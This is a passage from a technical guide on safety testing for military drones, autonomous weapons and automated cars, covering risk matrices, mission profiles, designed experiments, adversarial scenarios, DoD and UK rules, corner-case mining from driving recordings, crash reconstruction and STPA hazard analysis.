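The cut-offs in the matrix have a weaker basis than the aviation limit. According to a presentation from NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose them, and the figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed too low to approach. The committee had too few levels for each to cover a factor of ten, so "remote" spans a factor of 1,000. A fatal accident with a probability of 1 in 1,100 gets the same rating as one with a probability of 1 in 900,000.

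A bigger problem is that the Department of Defense lets each programme choose the unit for measuring probability, such as per flight hour, per missile firing, per mile or per lifetime of one item. Suppose the drone has a 5 in 10 million chance per flight hour of crashing and killing someone. Measured per flight hour, that is classed as improbable, and the risk is medium. Over a service life of 4,000 hours, the chance is 1 in 500, which is classed as occasional, and the risk is high. For a fleet of 200 such drones, the expected number of fatal crashes is 0.4. The danger is the same in all three calculations, but the programme manager can accept the risk alone when it is measured per flight hour.

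The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions. A reviewer should look for the denominator first and be suspicious of a rate per hour for a system that will fly for thousands of hours.

A revision may tighten some of this. A 2024 NDIA presentation reported that a technical working group had found 62 gaps in edition E, and that the Air Force would prepare an edition F if the responsible bodies recommended one. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) also criticizes the standard for offering little guidance on which countermeasures suit each level of risk. The paper proposes borrowing countermeasures from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles.

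### Rate software without a failure probability

The matrix needs a probability, and for software there usually isn't a credible one. A pump has a wear rate that engineers can measure on thousands of similar pumps, but a targeting program is typically the only one of its kind. The Department of Defense therefore replaces the probability with the amount of control that the software has:

| Control by the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
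|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: a safeguard or operator has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone else completes the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The number is a criticality index that sets the minimum amount of work. Index 1 requires the programme to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to conduct in-depth safety tests. At 2 the programme may skip the code analysis, and at 3 it may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no work. If the team leaves out work required at index 1, the risk counts as high until someone either pays for the work or formally accepts the risk. For work left out at indices 2, 3 and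 4, the risk counts as serious, medium and low, respectively.

This is a sensible way to handle missing data, because a programme can't get a low rating just by having none. But the index measures effort, which is a poor substitute for evidence when the software is a neural network. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, so an engineer could read every line of code and still not know which objects the network will mistake for tanks.

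The ratings also depend heavily on the human operator. If a person must approve each shot and there are independent backups, potentially catastrophic software moves from index 1 to 2. That change is reasonable if the operator catches mistakes, but human safeguards can fail. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a robotaxi that a school bus had no active signals. Testers should give operators some wrong recommendations under realistic time pressure and count how many they reject.

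### Use mission profiles as the baseline

A mission profile lists the phases of a mission in order, with the duration of each, the surrounding conditions and what the system has to do. Planners usually add a forecast of how often each type of mission will occur. Together these serve as the military baseline, much as recorded traffic does for cars. For the drone, the forecast and the test results might be:

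| Mission | Share of flights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Border patrol | 70% | 98% |
| Watching over a convoy | 25% | 90% |
| Search over defended territory | 5% | 30% |

The drone succeeds on 92.6% of its flights overall but performs poorly over defended territory, so the tester should report each mission separately. The mission shares are also much less certain than the frequency of cut-ins on a motorway, because they depend on a war that may never happen or may go differently than expected.

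Next, engineers identify the mission-essential functions, without which the mission fails. The drone has to fly, navigate, see and transmit. A broken spare radio needs repair but doesn't count as a mission failure. The programme should decide how to classify such cases before the test, when nobody knows which classification would improve the results.

The profile also helps to derive thresholds. Suppose the users want a 90% chance that no essential function fails during the ten hours. With a constant failure rate and a mean time M between such failures,

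e^(−10/M) = 0.9

so M has to be at least 95 hours. If the mission were only five hours long, 47 hours would be enough. Someone who changes the profile therefore changes the pass mark too.

### Calculate the failure-mode criticality number

To find out which parts threaten the mission most, engineers can calculate a criticality number for each way a part can fail. The formula comes from MIL-STD-1629A, an American standard of 1980. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1998, but the method is still in use. The number is

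C = λ × α × β × t

where λ is the failure rate of the part, α the share of its failures that take this particular form, β the chance that such a failure costs the mission, and t the operating time.

Suppose the drone's camera mount fails 50 times per million hours. In a fifth of these failures it jams, and a jam costs the mission half the time, because sometimes the crew can turn the whole aircraft to point the camera. For a ten-hour mission,

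C = 0.00005 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.00005

or one lost mission in 20,000. (The failure rate per hour happens to be the same number.) Adding up the numbers for all failure modes of the same severity gives the criticality of the part.

t should cover only the hours when a jam would matter, which include the trip out but not the trip home if the pictures have already arrived. If the mount can fail during transit at the same rate, t should be 8 hours and the number falls to 0.00004. β is often the weakest input because it tends to be an engineer's guess about what the crew would do.

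The 90% requirement allows one failure in ten missions, and the jammed camera mount uses up only 0.05% of that allowance. A tester with limited time should look at other problems, probably ones outside the list of failure modes. The formula covers only failure scenarios, but a mission can also fail when no part breaks. If enemy jamming blocked the pictures on one mission in 50, it would ruin 400 times as many missions as the camera mount.

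### Turn the mission into questions and measures

Operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, starts from critical operational issues. These are questions testers must answer before anyone decides whether to buy or field the system, such as "Can the drone unit find moving vehicles in time for the commander to act?" A good issue covers the whole unit, including the people and the radio links, because a good camera is no help if the pictures arrive an hour late.

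Each issue then gets measures of effectiveness and suitability. Measures of effectiveness show how well the unit accomplishes the mission, for example the share of vehicles it identifies within ten minutes. Measures of suitability show whether troops can use and maintain the system day after day, for example the hours between mission failures, the repair time and the training required. A drone that finds every vehicle when it flies but spends most of the week under repair can be effective but unsuitable. In the United States, these choices go into a test and evaluation master plan or strategy, the subject of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024).

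The minimum values mostly come from the users' requirements, so they reflect military need and what industry can deliver. They are harder for an outsider to check than a braking formula. A requirement of 80% of vehicles within ten minutes might be based on how quickly the vehicles disperse or on what the previous drone achieved, and a tester should find out which.

### Spread the tests over conditions and threats

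If test flights followed the mission profile, they would hardly ever include the difficult combinations of conditions. For example, if 40% of flights were at night, 10% in rain and 5% under jamming, independently of each other, all three would coincide on one flight in 500.

A designed experiment spreads the flights more evenly. Four factors with two levels each (day or night, dry or rain, jamming or none, parked or moving vehicles) give 16 combinations, and the team flies each once. Each level of each factor then gets eight flights, so all 16 flights help to measure all four effects. Two of the flights now combine night, rain and jamming.

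The design can also reveal interactions between conditions. Suppose the drone takes 20 seconds to deliver a usable image in dry weather without jamming, 30 seconds in rain and 35 seconds under jamming. A team that tested each difficulty alone would expect 45 seconds for both together. If delivery actually takes three minutes because the weakened signal keeps dropping out, a vehicle at 60 km/h will have moved 3 km by the time the image arrives. This corner case appears only in flights that combine rain and jamming.

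If 16 flights are too expensive, eight carefully chosen ones can separate the effect of each factor from the interactions between pairs of factors. But the interactions get mixed up with each other, so the team couldn't tell whether rain makes jamming worse or night makes moving vehicles harder to follow.

Testers prefer measures like time in seconds to success or failure. Only four of the 16 flights combine rain and jamming, and even if all four failed, the true success rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The results also need importance weights before they can be used as a forecast, because the test contains far more rain and jamming than the profile.

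### Why an opponent undermines exposure rates

Those weights assume that the exposure rates hold still. Rain doesn't become more common because a drone copes badly with it, but jamming does.

Suppose an opponent has a jamming technique that defeats nine out of ten drone missions it is used against, but uses it against only 1% of missions. The expected loss is 0.9% of missions, so a tester who ranks scenarios by exposure might put this one far down the list. Once the opponent notices that the technique works, they use it more often. If they use it against 60% of missions, the expected loss rises to 54%. The rare scenario has become the normal one because the drone was vulnerable to it.

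This happened to Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses satellite navigation. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that it hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Testers could have measured the first figure perfectly and still failed to predict how the shell would perform once the jamming changed.

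It makes more sense to choose hostile scenarios by how much damage a technique would do, what it would cost the opponent and how quickly they could spread it than by how often it has been used. A cheap technique that blinds the drone belongs in the test set even if nobody has ever used it. The reasonable limit is what a real opponent could do with equipment they have or could soon get. Every system fails against an opponent with unlimited money and perfect knowledge, so testing against one doesn't help anyone choose between systems.

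A test can include a team that plays the opponent and is free to change its tactics. However, this undermines a designed experiment because flights under different tactics are not comparable. Testers can avoid the conflict by flying the fixed combinations first and leaving the free play until afterwards.

### American rules for AI and autonomy

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains the operational test rules for AI, requires a set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must include both familiar kinds of input and new ones that show whether the system copes with changed conditions. This is close to a split between baseline and critical scenarios, but not the same, because a familiar scene can still be deadly.

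The test plan must identify conditions that may push the system outside its expected limits, and include simulation for those too rare or dangerous to stage. Tests of how well the system survives attack must cover attempts to poison its data or deceive it. After the system is fielded, testers must watch for drift, where the inputs gradually stop resembling those used in testing.

The manual sets no numerical threshold for "infrequent" or "dangerous", so each programme has to set its own. It also excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, which is a serious gap in 2026. Two further guidebooks cover the engineering tests that come before operational testing: the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and one on autonomous systems, completed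 in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing. The Department's 2023 version of the directive keeps this requirement and also requires the weapons to work as expected against opponents who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The weapons must stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if they cannot, stop or ask the operator. Testers can check this by, for example, jamming a loitering munition until it can no longer determine its position, then seeing whether it breaks off the attack.

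This policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, so testers should check which version applies. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a hasty revision could shorten testing, and that opponents could then deliberately trigger accidents with badly tested weapons (Gallego, 2026). This fear is reasonable because opponents adapt. The argument for frequent updates is that the technology changes quickly, and a rule from 2023 may not fit it.

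Testing requirements also depend on what the directive covers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. Otherwise, the software may face lighter tests than the drone, even though its mistakes are the most consequential.

### The British approach

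The UK Ministry of Defence has no equivalent of the American matrix that every programme must use. Its safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires a safety case, and the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, a project must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Suppose a sensor would cut the chance that the drone kills someone during its service life from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. At £2 million per death prevented, which is roughly what British officials use, the benefit is £2,000 per drone. The sensor would probably be compulsory if it cost £3,000, which is only slightly out of proportion to the benefit, but not if it cost £50,000. American programmes also have to reduce risks as far as possible, but only "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", which gives the manager much more discretion.

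In November 2024, the ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which requires projects to assess and manage the risks of AI throughout its life. Earlier policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Neither sets a threshold for calling a scenario critical.

### What the public can see

An October 2001 report by the Pentagon's operational test office is a rare published example of the difference between routine and stressing conditions. The office found that the Predator, a remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft, performed well in daylight and clear weather. Rain, which is not an extreme condition, seriously limited its missions, as did poor accuracy in locating targets and unreliable communications. The office judged the aircraft neither effective nor suitable. The Air Force used it in Afghanistan anyway,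 and it became one of the best-known aircraft of that war. The office's judgement and the Air Force's decision can both be right, because a commander can often wait for a clear day. An autonomous drone would have to recognise for itself that the weather had become too bad.

Reports on current systems reveal less. Since its report for 2021, the test office has produced a less detailed public edition of its annual review alongside the fuller one for officials. The threat data used in a test, such as the assumed jamming power, are usually classified, as are the exact conditions in which a weapon fails. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists a classified annex among the documents due under the June order.

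The Pentagon also discloses little about which autonomous weapons have gone through the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some of them. DefenseScoop (2023) asked repeatedly over several months and got no clear answer. Congress has since demanded notification when the department waives the review, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but that doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

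Some of this secrecy is justified, because an opponent could use a published threshold to work out exactly how hard to push the system. But it means outsiders can check only the method, not the numbers. They can see that a programme must test against countermeasures, for example, but not whether the countermeasures used were any good.

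## Find corner cases in recorded operation

The criteria for road, air and military systems help testers sort scenarios they have already written down. Corner cases are often missing from the list because nobody thought of that combination of conditions. A large fleet will have driven through some of them, but they are hard to find among recordings of uneventful driving.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its own recordings to build a public dataset. Automatic rules and image-interpreting AI models selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of these, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 driven. The dataset includes rare scenarios of every kind, so only some are corner cases in the sense of normal conditions that combine badly.

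### From recording to repeatable test

The work usually has five steps:

1. Choose triggers. A trigger is a rule that marks a moment for closer inspection, such as a time to collision (TTC) below 1 second.
2. Run the triggers over all recordings and cut out a clip around each marked moment. The clip should include the approach, which shows whether the car could have slowed down earlier.
3. Remove near-duplicates.
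4. Have people review what remains and discard sensor errors and ordinary driving.
5. Turn each remaining case into a test that gives the same conditions every time.

Duplicates are a problem because one jammed motorway exit can supply hundreds of almost identical cut-ins. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) represents each scenario as a network of road users and lanes, which places recordings of the same situation close together even if the details differ. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) sorts crash records into 20 groups, based on 14 scenario templates and a numerical summary of each written account. The written accounts helped separate crashes that fit the same template but happened in different contexts. A tester who keeps one case per group should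 also record the group's size, because 500 similar cut-ins may need only one test but are evidence of high exposure.

The simplest way to do the last step is to put the automated car in the place of a recorded vehicle and let everyone else repeat their recorded movements. But if the automated car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind will run into it because it cannot react. Ponn and colleagues replayed 650 of the most complex motorway scenarios in the highD drone recordings and had to discard 234 of them because of accidents that weren't the automated car's fault. Simulated drivers who react would avoid this, but the test would then no longer match what happened on the road.

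Another option is Waymo's dataset, in which experts rate, from 0 to 10, three possible paths for the five seconds after the decisive moment in a clip. The software under test gets a rated path's score if its planned path stays close to that path, and a lower score if it strays. This works even for a flock of birds, for which TTC is hard to calculate. But the score covers only the plan, not what would happen once the car followed it.

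### What each trigger finds

| Trigger | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low TTC | Fast approaches | Tailgating, objects that the sensors did not detect |
| Hard braking | Late reactions, needless braking | Swerves, dangers that nobody reacted to |
| Human takeover | Situations in which the driver distrusted the car | Dangers that the driver overlooked |
| Disagreement between sensors or models | Perception errors, cars stuck for no reason | Errors that both share |
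| Novelty detection | Unusual conditions and combinations | Common dangers |

Braking and TTC can flag different events. In *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026), braking began at an average TTC of 8.4 seconds, far above the usual thresholds of 1 to 3 seconds. However, the study's threshold for hard braking is 0.5 m/s², which is less deceleration than the automated car needs for a merge 100 m ahead.

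Stricter limits can still produce too many events. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found 1,646 harsh manoeuvres in 2,644 km of remotely controlled driving in Las Vegas, or one every 1.6 km. At that rate, ten thousand cars each driving 200 km a day would produce 1.2 million events daily. Only some would be dangerous, and according to *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020), someone has to check the video to find out which.

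Searching recordings for takeovers also finds cases that a braking trigger misses. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 308 takeovers in which drivers switched off a driving system while closing in on the vehicle ahead. Drivers braked first in only 209. They steered first in 18. They pressed the accelerator in 15, perhaps because the car was driving too cautiously.

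*DRARL* (2025), which studied 2,843 takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou, points out that drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the car's decisions. The tester should therefore simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Once a car drives without anyone at the wheel, takeovers are no longer available as a trigger, although requests for remote assistance may partly replace them.

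Disagreement triggers can find faults that involve no sudden movement. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which collects training cases in a simulator, flags a car that has stood almost still for ten seconds while an expert model would have driven on. Triggers based on low TTC or hard braking would miss this car. On real roads, a developer could compare the car's decisions with those of a larger model that is too slow to run on board. A developer could also compare sensors. If the radar reports a vehicle in haze and the camera doesn't, the clip is worth keeping, but if both miss the vehicle, the trigger doesn't fire.

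Developers now also use general-purpose AI models as triggers. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the difficulty of 30-second clips from the robotaxi developer Motional on a scale from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed 82% of them as rare or challenging. That is a high share of correct alarms, but it doesn't measure how many difficult clips scored below 5.

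Their selection rule counts an unusual object or event only if it made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. This sensibly excludes a strange object beside the road, but it also excludes every danger that the car failed to notice, and those may be the most important cases for a safety test.

Analysts can also search recordings with a plain-language description, such as "a slow car merging in rain against a low sun." *SMc2f* (2026) develops this approach further. Searching this way is much faster than watching the recordings, but it finds only combinations that someone has thought of.

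### Corner cases by level

A dirty camera and a reckless driver require different detection methods, so *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect. The paper uses "corner case" for anything unexpected, including single rare objects that Koopman would call edge cases.

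| Level | Example | Suggested detection method |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels, glare at the end of a tunnel | Compare predicted and actual positions of faulty pixels; train a classifier to recognise glare |
| Domain | Heavy snow, traffic that drives on the left | Measure how far the images differ from the training data |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | Look for areas where the neural network is uncertain, or reconstruct the image and compare |
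| Scene | A fallen tree on the road, a crowd of demonstrators | Use uncertainty for misplaced objects, and count objects to find unusual numbers |
| Scenario | A car that suddenly changes lanes without indicating | Predict the next image and compare it with the real one |

Training a detector on examples of corner cases works well for glare, because glare always looks much the same. At the object level, it can make detection worse, because a detector that has learned to recognise bears and lions may miss a sofa. Breitenstein and colleagues therefore recommend training on normal images only.

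The motorway cut-in belongs to the scenario level because a single image of it may look normal. This level has three subtypes: "risky" scenarios are dangerous but familiar from the training data, "anomalous" ones are dangerous and unfamiliar, and "novel" ones are unfamiliar but harmless. An abrupt cut-in is risky if the training data included similar ones and anomalous otherwise.

Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) shows that their version replaces the pixel level with a hardware level, for faults such as a broken lens, and a physical level, for effects such as dirt on the lens. This helps testers separate failure scenarios, such as a broken lens, from cases where dirt can cause errors in a camera that works as built.

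Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such schemes rest on examples that humans find difficult. The five-level scheme lists a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, yet BMW and Daimler sell systems that drive by themselves only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead call an input a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

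P(sensor input, correct label) ≈ 0

The definition rightly depends on the system, and it suggests a remedy in collecting more data of that kind. But it implies that fog stops being a corner case once the training data contain fog, even if the system still handles it badly. It also fits poorly where the difficulty lies in behaviour. For example, a child may run out from behind a parked van even though every image up to that moment looks familiar. Schmidt and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

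### Let a program look for unusual driving

Novelty detection doesn't require a list of dangers. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) applied it to 100 hours of test drives on European roads in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*. They cut the recordings into 6-second windows, each starting 3 seconds after the last, and described each window by features such as change in speed, rain, road condition and collision risk. They divided the change in speed by the highest speed in the window, so slowing from 90 to 50 km/h counts as 0.44 and slowing from 30 to 10 km/h counts as 0.67.

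The program, an isolation forest, picks a feature at random, splits the windows at a random value and repeats this until each window stands alone. Unusual windows need fewer splits. A window that needs h splits on average gets the score

s = 2^(−h/c)

where c depends on the sample size and is about 10.2 for the 256 windows in each sample here. A window that stands alone after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 splits scores 0.44. An improved version, the deep isolation forest, first passes the features through neural networks with random weights. Windows can then stand out because of a combination of features, even if each value is ordinary.

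The recordings were unlabelled, so the team wrote rules for what should count as abnormal, such as poor lane keeping in heavy rain. These rules flagged 550 windows, about 2% of the data. They flagged 84 of the deep version's 100 highest-scoring windows and 65 of the simple version's, compared with 12 of 100 randomly chosen windows.

The deep version clearly agrees better with the rules, but the reported figures are inconsistent. If the rules flag 2% of the data, a random sample of 100 windows should contain about two flagged windows, not 12. Le and colleagues also write that the program detects 84% of the rule-based anomalies, but 84 out of 550 is only 15%. More importantly, the rules use the same features as the program, so agreement doesn't prove that the windows were dangerous. The 16 windows that the rules didn't flag could be false alarms or the unknown cases that the tester wants.

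The team therefore looked at video of the most extreme windows. They found an abrupt, unsignaled lane change that forced the car to brake, and a low TTC while the camera image was blurred. The second is a good corner case for testing because the car had little time to react and poor camera data. Other high-scoring windows may be rare but harmless, and tailgating may score low because it is so common, so the method works best alongside a criticality measure.

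### Search for difficult traffic instead of human near misses

In recordings of human drivers, a low TTC may reflect the driver's mistake rather than a difficult situation. An earlier study cited one vehicle in highD as an example of a critical scenario. Ponn and colleagues gave that scenario a complexity score of 0.37, just below the average of 0.38, because traffic was moving at about 20 km/h and the vehicle had plenty of room to swerve. They conclude that the driver handled an easy situation badly and that the scenario adds nothing to a general test set.

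A situation can also look harmless in a recording but be critical for an automated car. Light haze, for example, might hide the car ahead from an automated car's camera, but a human driver barely notices it, so it sets off neither a TTC trigger nor a braking trigger. Testers can find such cases by running the automated car's software on the recorded sensor data and looking for places where it overlooks something that the driver clearly responded to. Drone recordings like highD don't allow this because they contain no view from the car.

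Ponn and colleagues search for difficult traffic instead. They treat each recorded vehicle as the automated car, drop the 500 with no other traffic nearby, and predict every vehicle's path to find scenarios in which another vehicle forces the automated car to react. They sort these 67,455 scenarios into nine types by how the other vehicle moves and calculate the complexity score for each scenario. Only eight scenarios score in the top third of the scale.

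To check whether the score predicts trouble, they simulated a simple automated car in 650 scenarios each of the lowest, average and highest complexity. After the discards, the results were:

| Complexity | Scenarios | Accidents caused by the automated car | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 645 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Average | 595 | 13 | 2.2% |
| Highest | 416 | 22 | 5.3% |

The score therefore picked out scenarios that were harder for this car. The team tested only one simple driving program, so their results do not show that the ranking is valid for all automated cars, as they suggest. The two accidents in the lowest group also show that a tester should keep some scenarios ranked as easy. Because the score covers only the movements of other traffic, it cannot identify scenarios made harder by haze or a low sun.

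The drone filmed a 420 m stretch, which vehicles typically crossed in 13.6 seconds, so problems that build up over a longer distance are also missing. TÜV SÜD, a company that tests and certifies vehicles, funded the work. A small set of difficult scenarios would suit such a company's spot checks, but a developer needs a wider search.

### Rebuild fatal crashes

Fleet recordings contain few severe crashes. *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) reports about one fatal accident per 226 million km of driving in Germany. Police files cover far more traffic than any test fleet, and engineers can use them to reconstruct how a crash happened.

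Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running a robotaxi service. They identified all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017 and excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or maps, or speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the movements in these crashes without knowing the study's purpose or which company would run the simulations.

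Waymo's software then replaced one driver at a time. In 52 simulations it replaced the "initiator", who had made the first unexpected move, and in 39 it replaced the "responder", who had to react. The team timed each responder simulation so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash. They ran every case five times and used the worst result.

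| Role | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The result for initiators is perfect partly because many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across oncoming traffic, and a car that obeys the rules avoids these crashes. The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided collisions, the software needed no emergency manoeuvre, often because it slowed down early. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. With only 39 simulations, the 95% confidence interval for the share of avoided collisions runs from about 67% to 91%.

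A distracted or drunk driver is easy to outperform, so the team later added a stricter comparison. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2022) simulated a sober human driver who always watches the danger in the 16 responder cases that had required an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the collisions and the simulated driver avoided 10. A difference of two cases is too small to show which is better at avoiding collisions. The simulated driver also started at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison leaves out any advantage from driving more cautiously beforehand.

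All the authors worked for Waymo, which had an interest in a good result. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) said the original study was meant to prove that the company's robot drivers are safer than humans, and Claims Journal (2021) noted that it was not an independent assessment. The blind reconstruction is a safeguard, but Waymo supplied the software, the simulator and the model of its own sensors. That model assumed typical sensor performance, and the simulations mostly left out surrounding traffic that might have blocked the view. An independent laboratory could reduce these doubts by repeating the simulations with worse visibility and slightly different timing.

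Such variations are also the best way to derive corner cases from old crashes. If a car turned left in front of another in daylight, the tester can add a low sun, a wet road or a lorry that hides the turning car. The Chandler crashes can't be varied to produce a motorway cut-in at 90 km/h, because the study excluded faster roads. They also involve only human mistakes. Police files from before automated cars will not include a crash that began when a camera failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, so the tester has to work out such cases from the design of the system.

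## Find corner cases by hazard analysis and simulation

Engineers can look for dangerous combinations of factors before any vehicle encounters them. One method is to reason backwards from a hypothetical accident to its possible causes, which can reveal factors missing from the simulator. Another is to run many simulations, using an algorithm to search for the worst cases. This can find combinations of known factors that nobody would have thought to try.

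### Trace an accident back through the controls

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for products that depend heavily on software. It looks for losses of control, so it also covers accidents in which no part fails, as *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains. The analysis has four steps:

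1. Name the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead.
2. Draw the control structure, which consists of every controller, the commands it gives and the information it gets back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, engineers ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
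4. Work out loss scenarios. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), these include cases where the controller gives an unsafe command and cases where the command is right but the system doesn't carry it out properly.

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) lists 27 unsafe control actions for an automated car on a motorway. In one, the driving computer supplies no valid path while the car is going too fast. This could happen if the car loses contact with a remote server and receives wrong signals.

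*A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes how to turn such results into tests. One extension of STPA uses tables to combine the values a controller relies on. For a braking command, these might be the gap (short or long), the speed of the car ahead (slower or not) and the grip (good or poor). Engineers then decide whether late braking would be dangerous in each of the eight combinations.

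The results of STPA depend on what the engineers remember to include. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies STPA to cars that pass too close to pedestrians. It notes that if the team forgets a dangerous behaviour, the analysis will also miss the commands that could cause it and all of those commands' loss scenarios.

### Find out why critical situations arise

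Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, start from traffic instead of the car's design. They aim to reduce the endless variety of traffic to a manageable list of "criticality phenomena", factors associated with higher criticality, such as a slippery road. Analysts then explain how each factor causes danger and derive a safety principle that prevents or reduces that danger.

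A single crash can involve many such factors. In *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, Schoenawa and Neurohr found 16 in one fatal accident, including night, rain, tram rails, dark clothing, reduced grip and a road user who ran a red light. The list alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) uses the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate the causes of critical situations from factors that merely occur alongside them. Suppose cars with their wipers on get into more critical situations because of the rain. P(critical | wipers on) is then high, but switching the wipers off would not make anyone safer. Pearl writes P(critical | do(wipers on)) for the probability if someone switches the wipers on regardless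 of the weather, and this would be no higher than usual. A safety principle should act on factors that raise this second probability.

The main example is a coefficient of friction of 0.4 or less between tyres and road. Criticality is measured as the higher of the brake threat number (BTN) and the steer threat number. Analysts first check whether temperature, weather and tyres explain when friction is low. They then check whether low friction explains the rise in criticality, how strong the effect is, and finally whether a proposed rule reduces that effect.

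One rule they sketch is that the car should not operate when precipitation is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is 0°C or below. The final check is necessary because the car could obey this rule and still drive on black ice. A light drizzle can cover a frozen road with ice, and the ice remains after the rain stops.

Neurohr (2021) describes the analysis as a loop that continues until the analysts have explained all the phenomena in the data. The analysis assumes that relevant phenomena will leave traces in the data as more is collected. This is reasonable for slippery roads, but haze that blinds only one type of camera would leave no trace in recordings of human drivers. STPA is more likely to find such a problem because it starts from the system's own sensors and commands.

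### Take a slippery road from cause to test

The two methods work well together. In the motorway cut-in, an automated car travelling at 90 km/h encounters a car merging at 50 km/h. The hazard is a gap too short for braking, and one unsafe control action is braking too late on a slippery road. A possible loss scenario is that the automated car's software assumes dry-road grip because it can measure grip only while braking.

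Suppose a simplified planner holds its speed until avoiding the collision would take 60% of its estimated maximum braking. The estimate is 6 m/s², so the car starts to brake when it needs 3.6 m/s², at a gap of 17.1 m. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, however, the road allows only 3.9 m/s². The reaction and build-up times that the EU assumes use up 2.8 m of the gap. The car then has 14.4 m left but needs 15.8 m, so it hits the other car at about 12 km/h.

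In the concrete test, a vehicle merges 25 m ahead on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and the car passes if it avoids a collision. With an accurate grip estimate, the planner would brake immediately and pass. The same merge on a dry road would not reveal the fault, because the planner would pass even if it braked late. The tester should run both versions, because a failure only on the wet road suggests that the grip estimate is at fault.

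### Let an algorithm choose the next run

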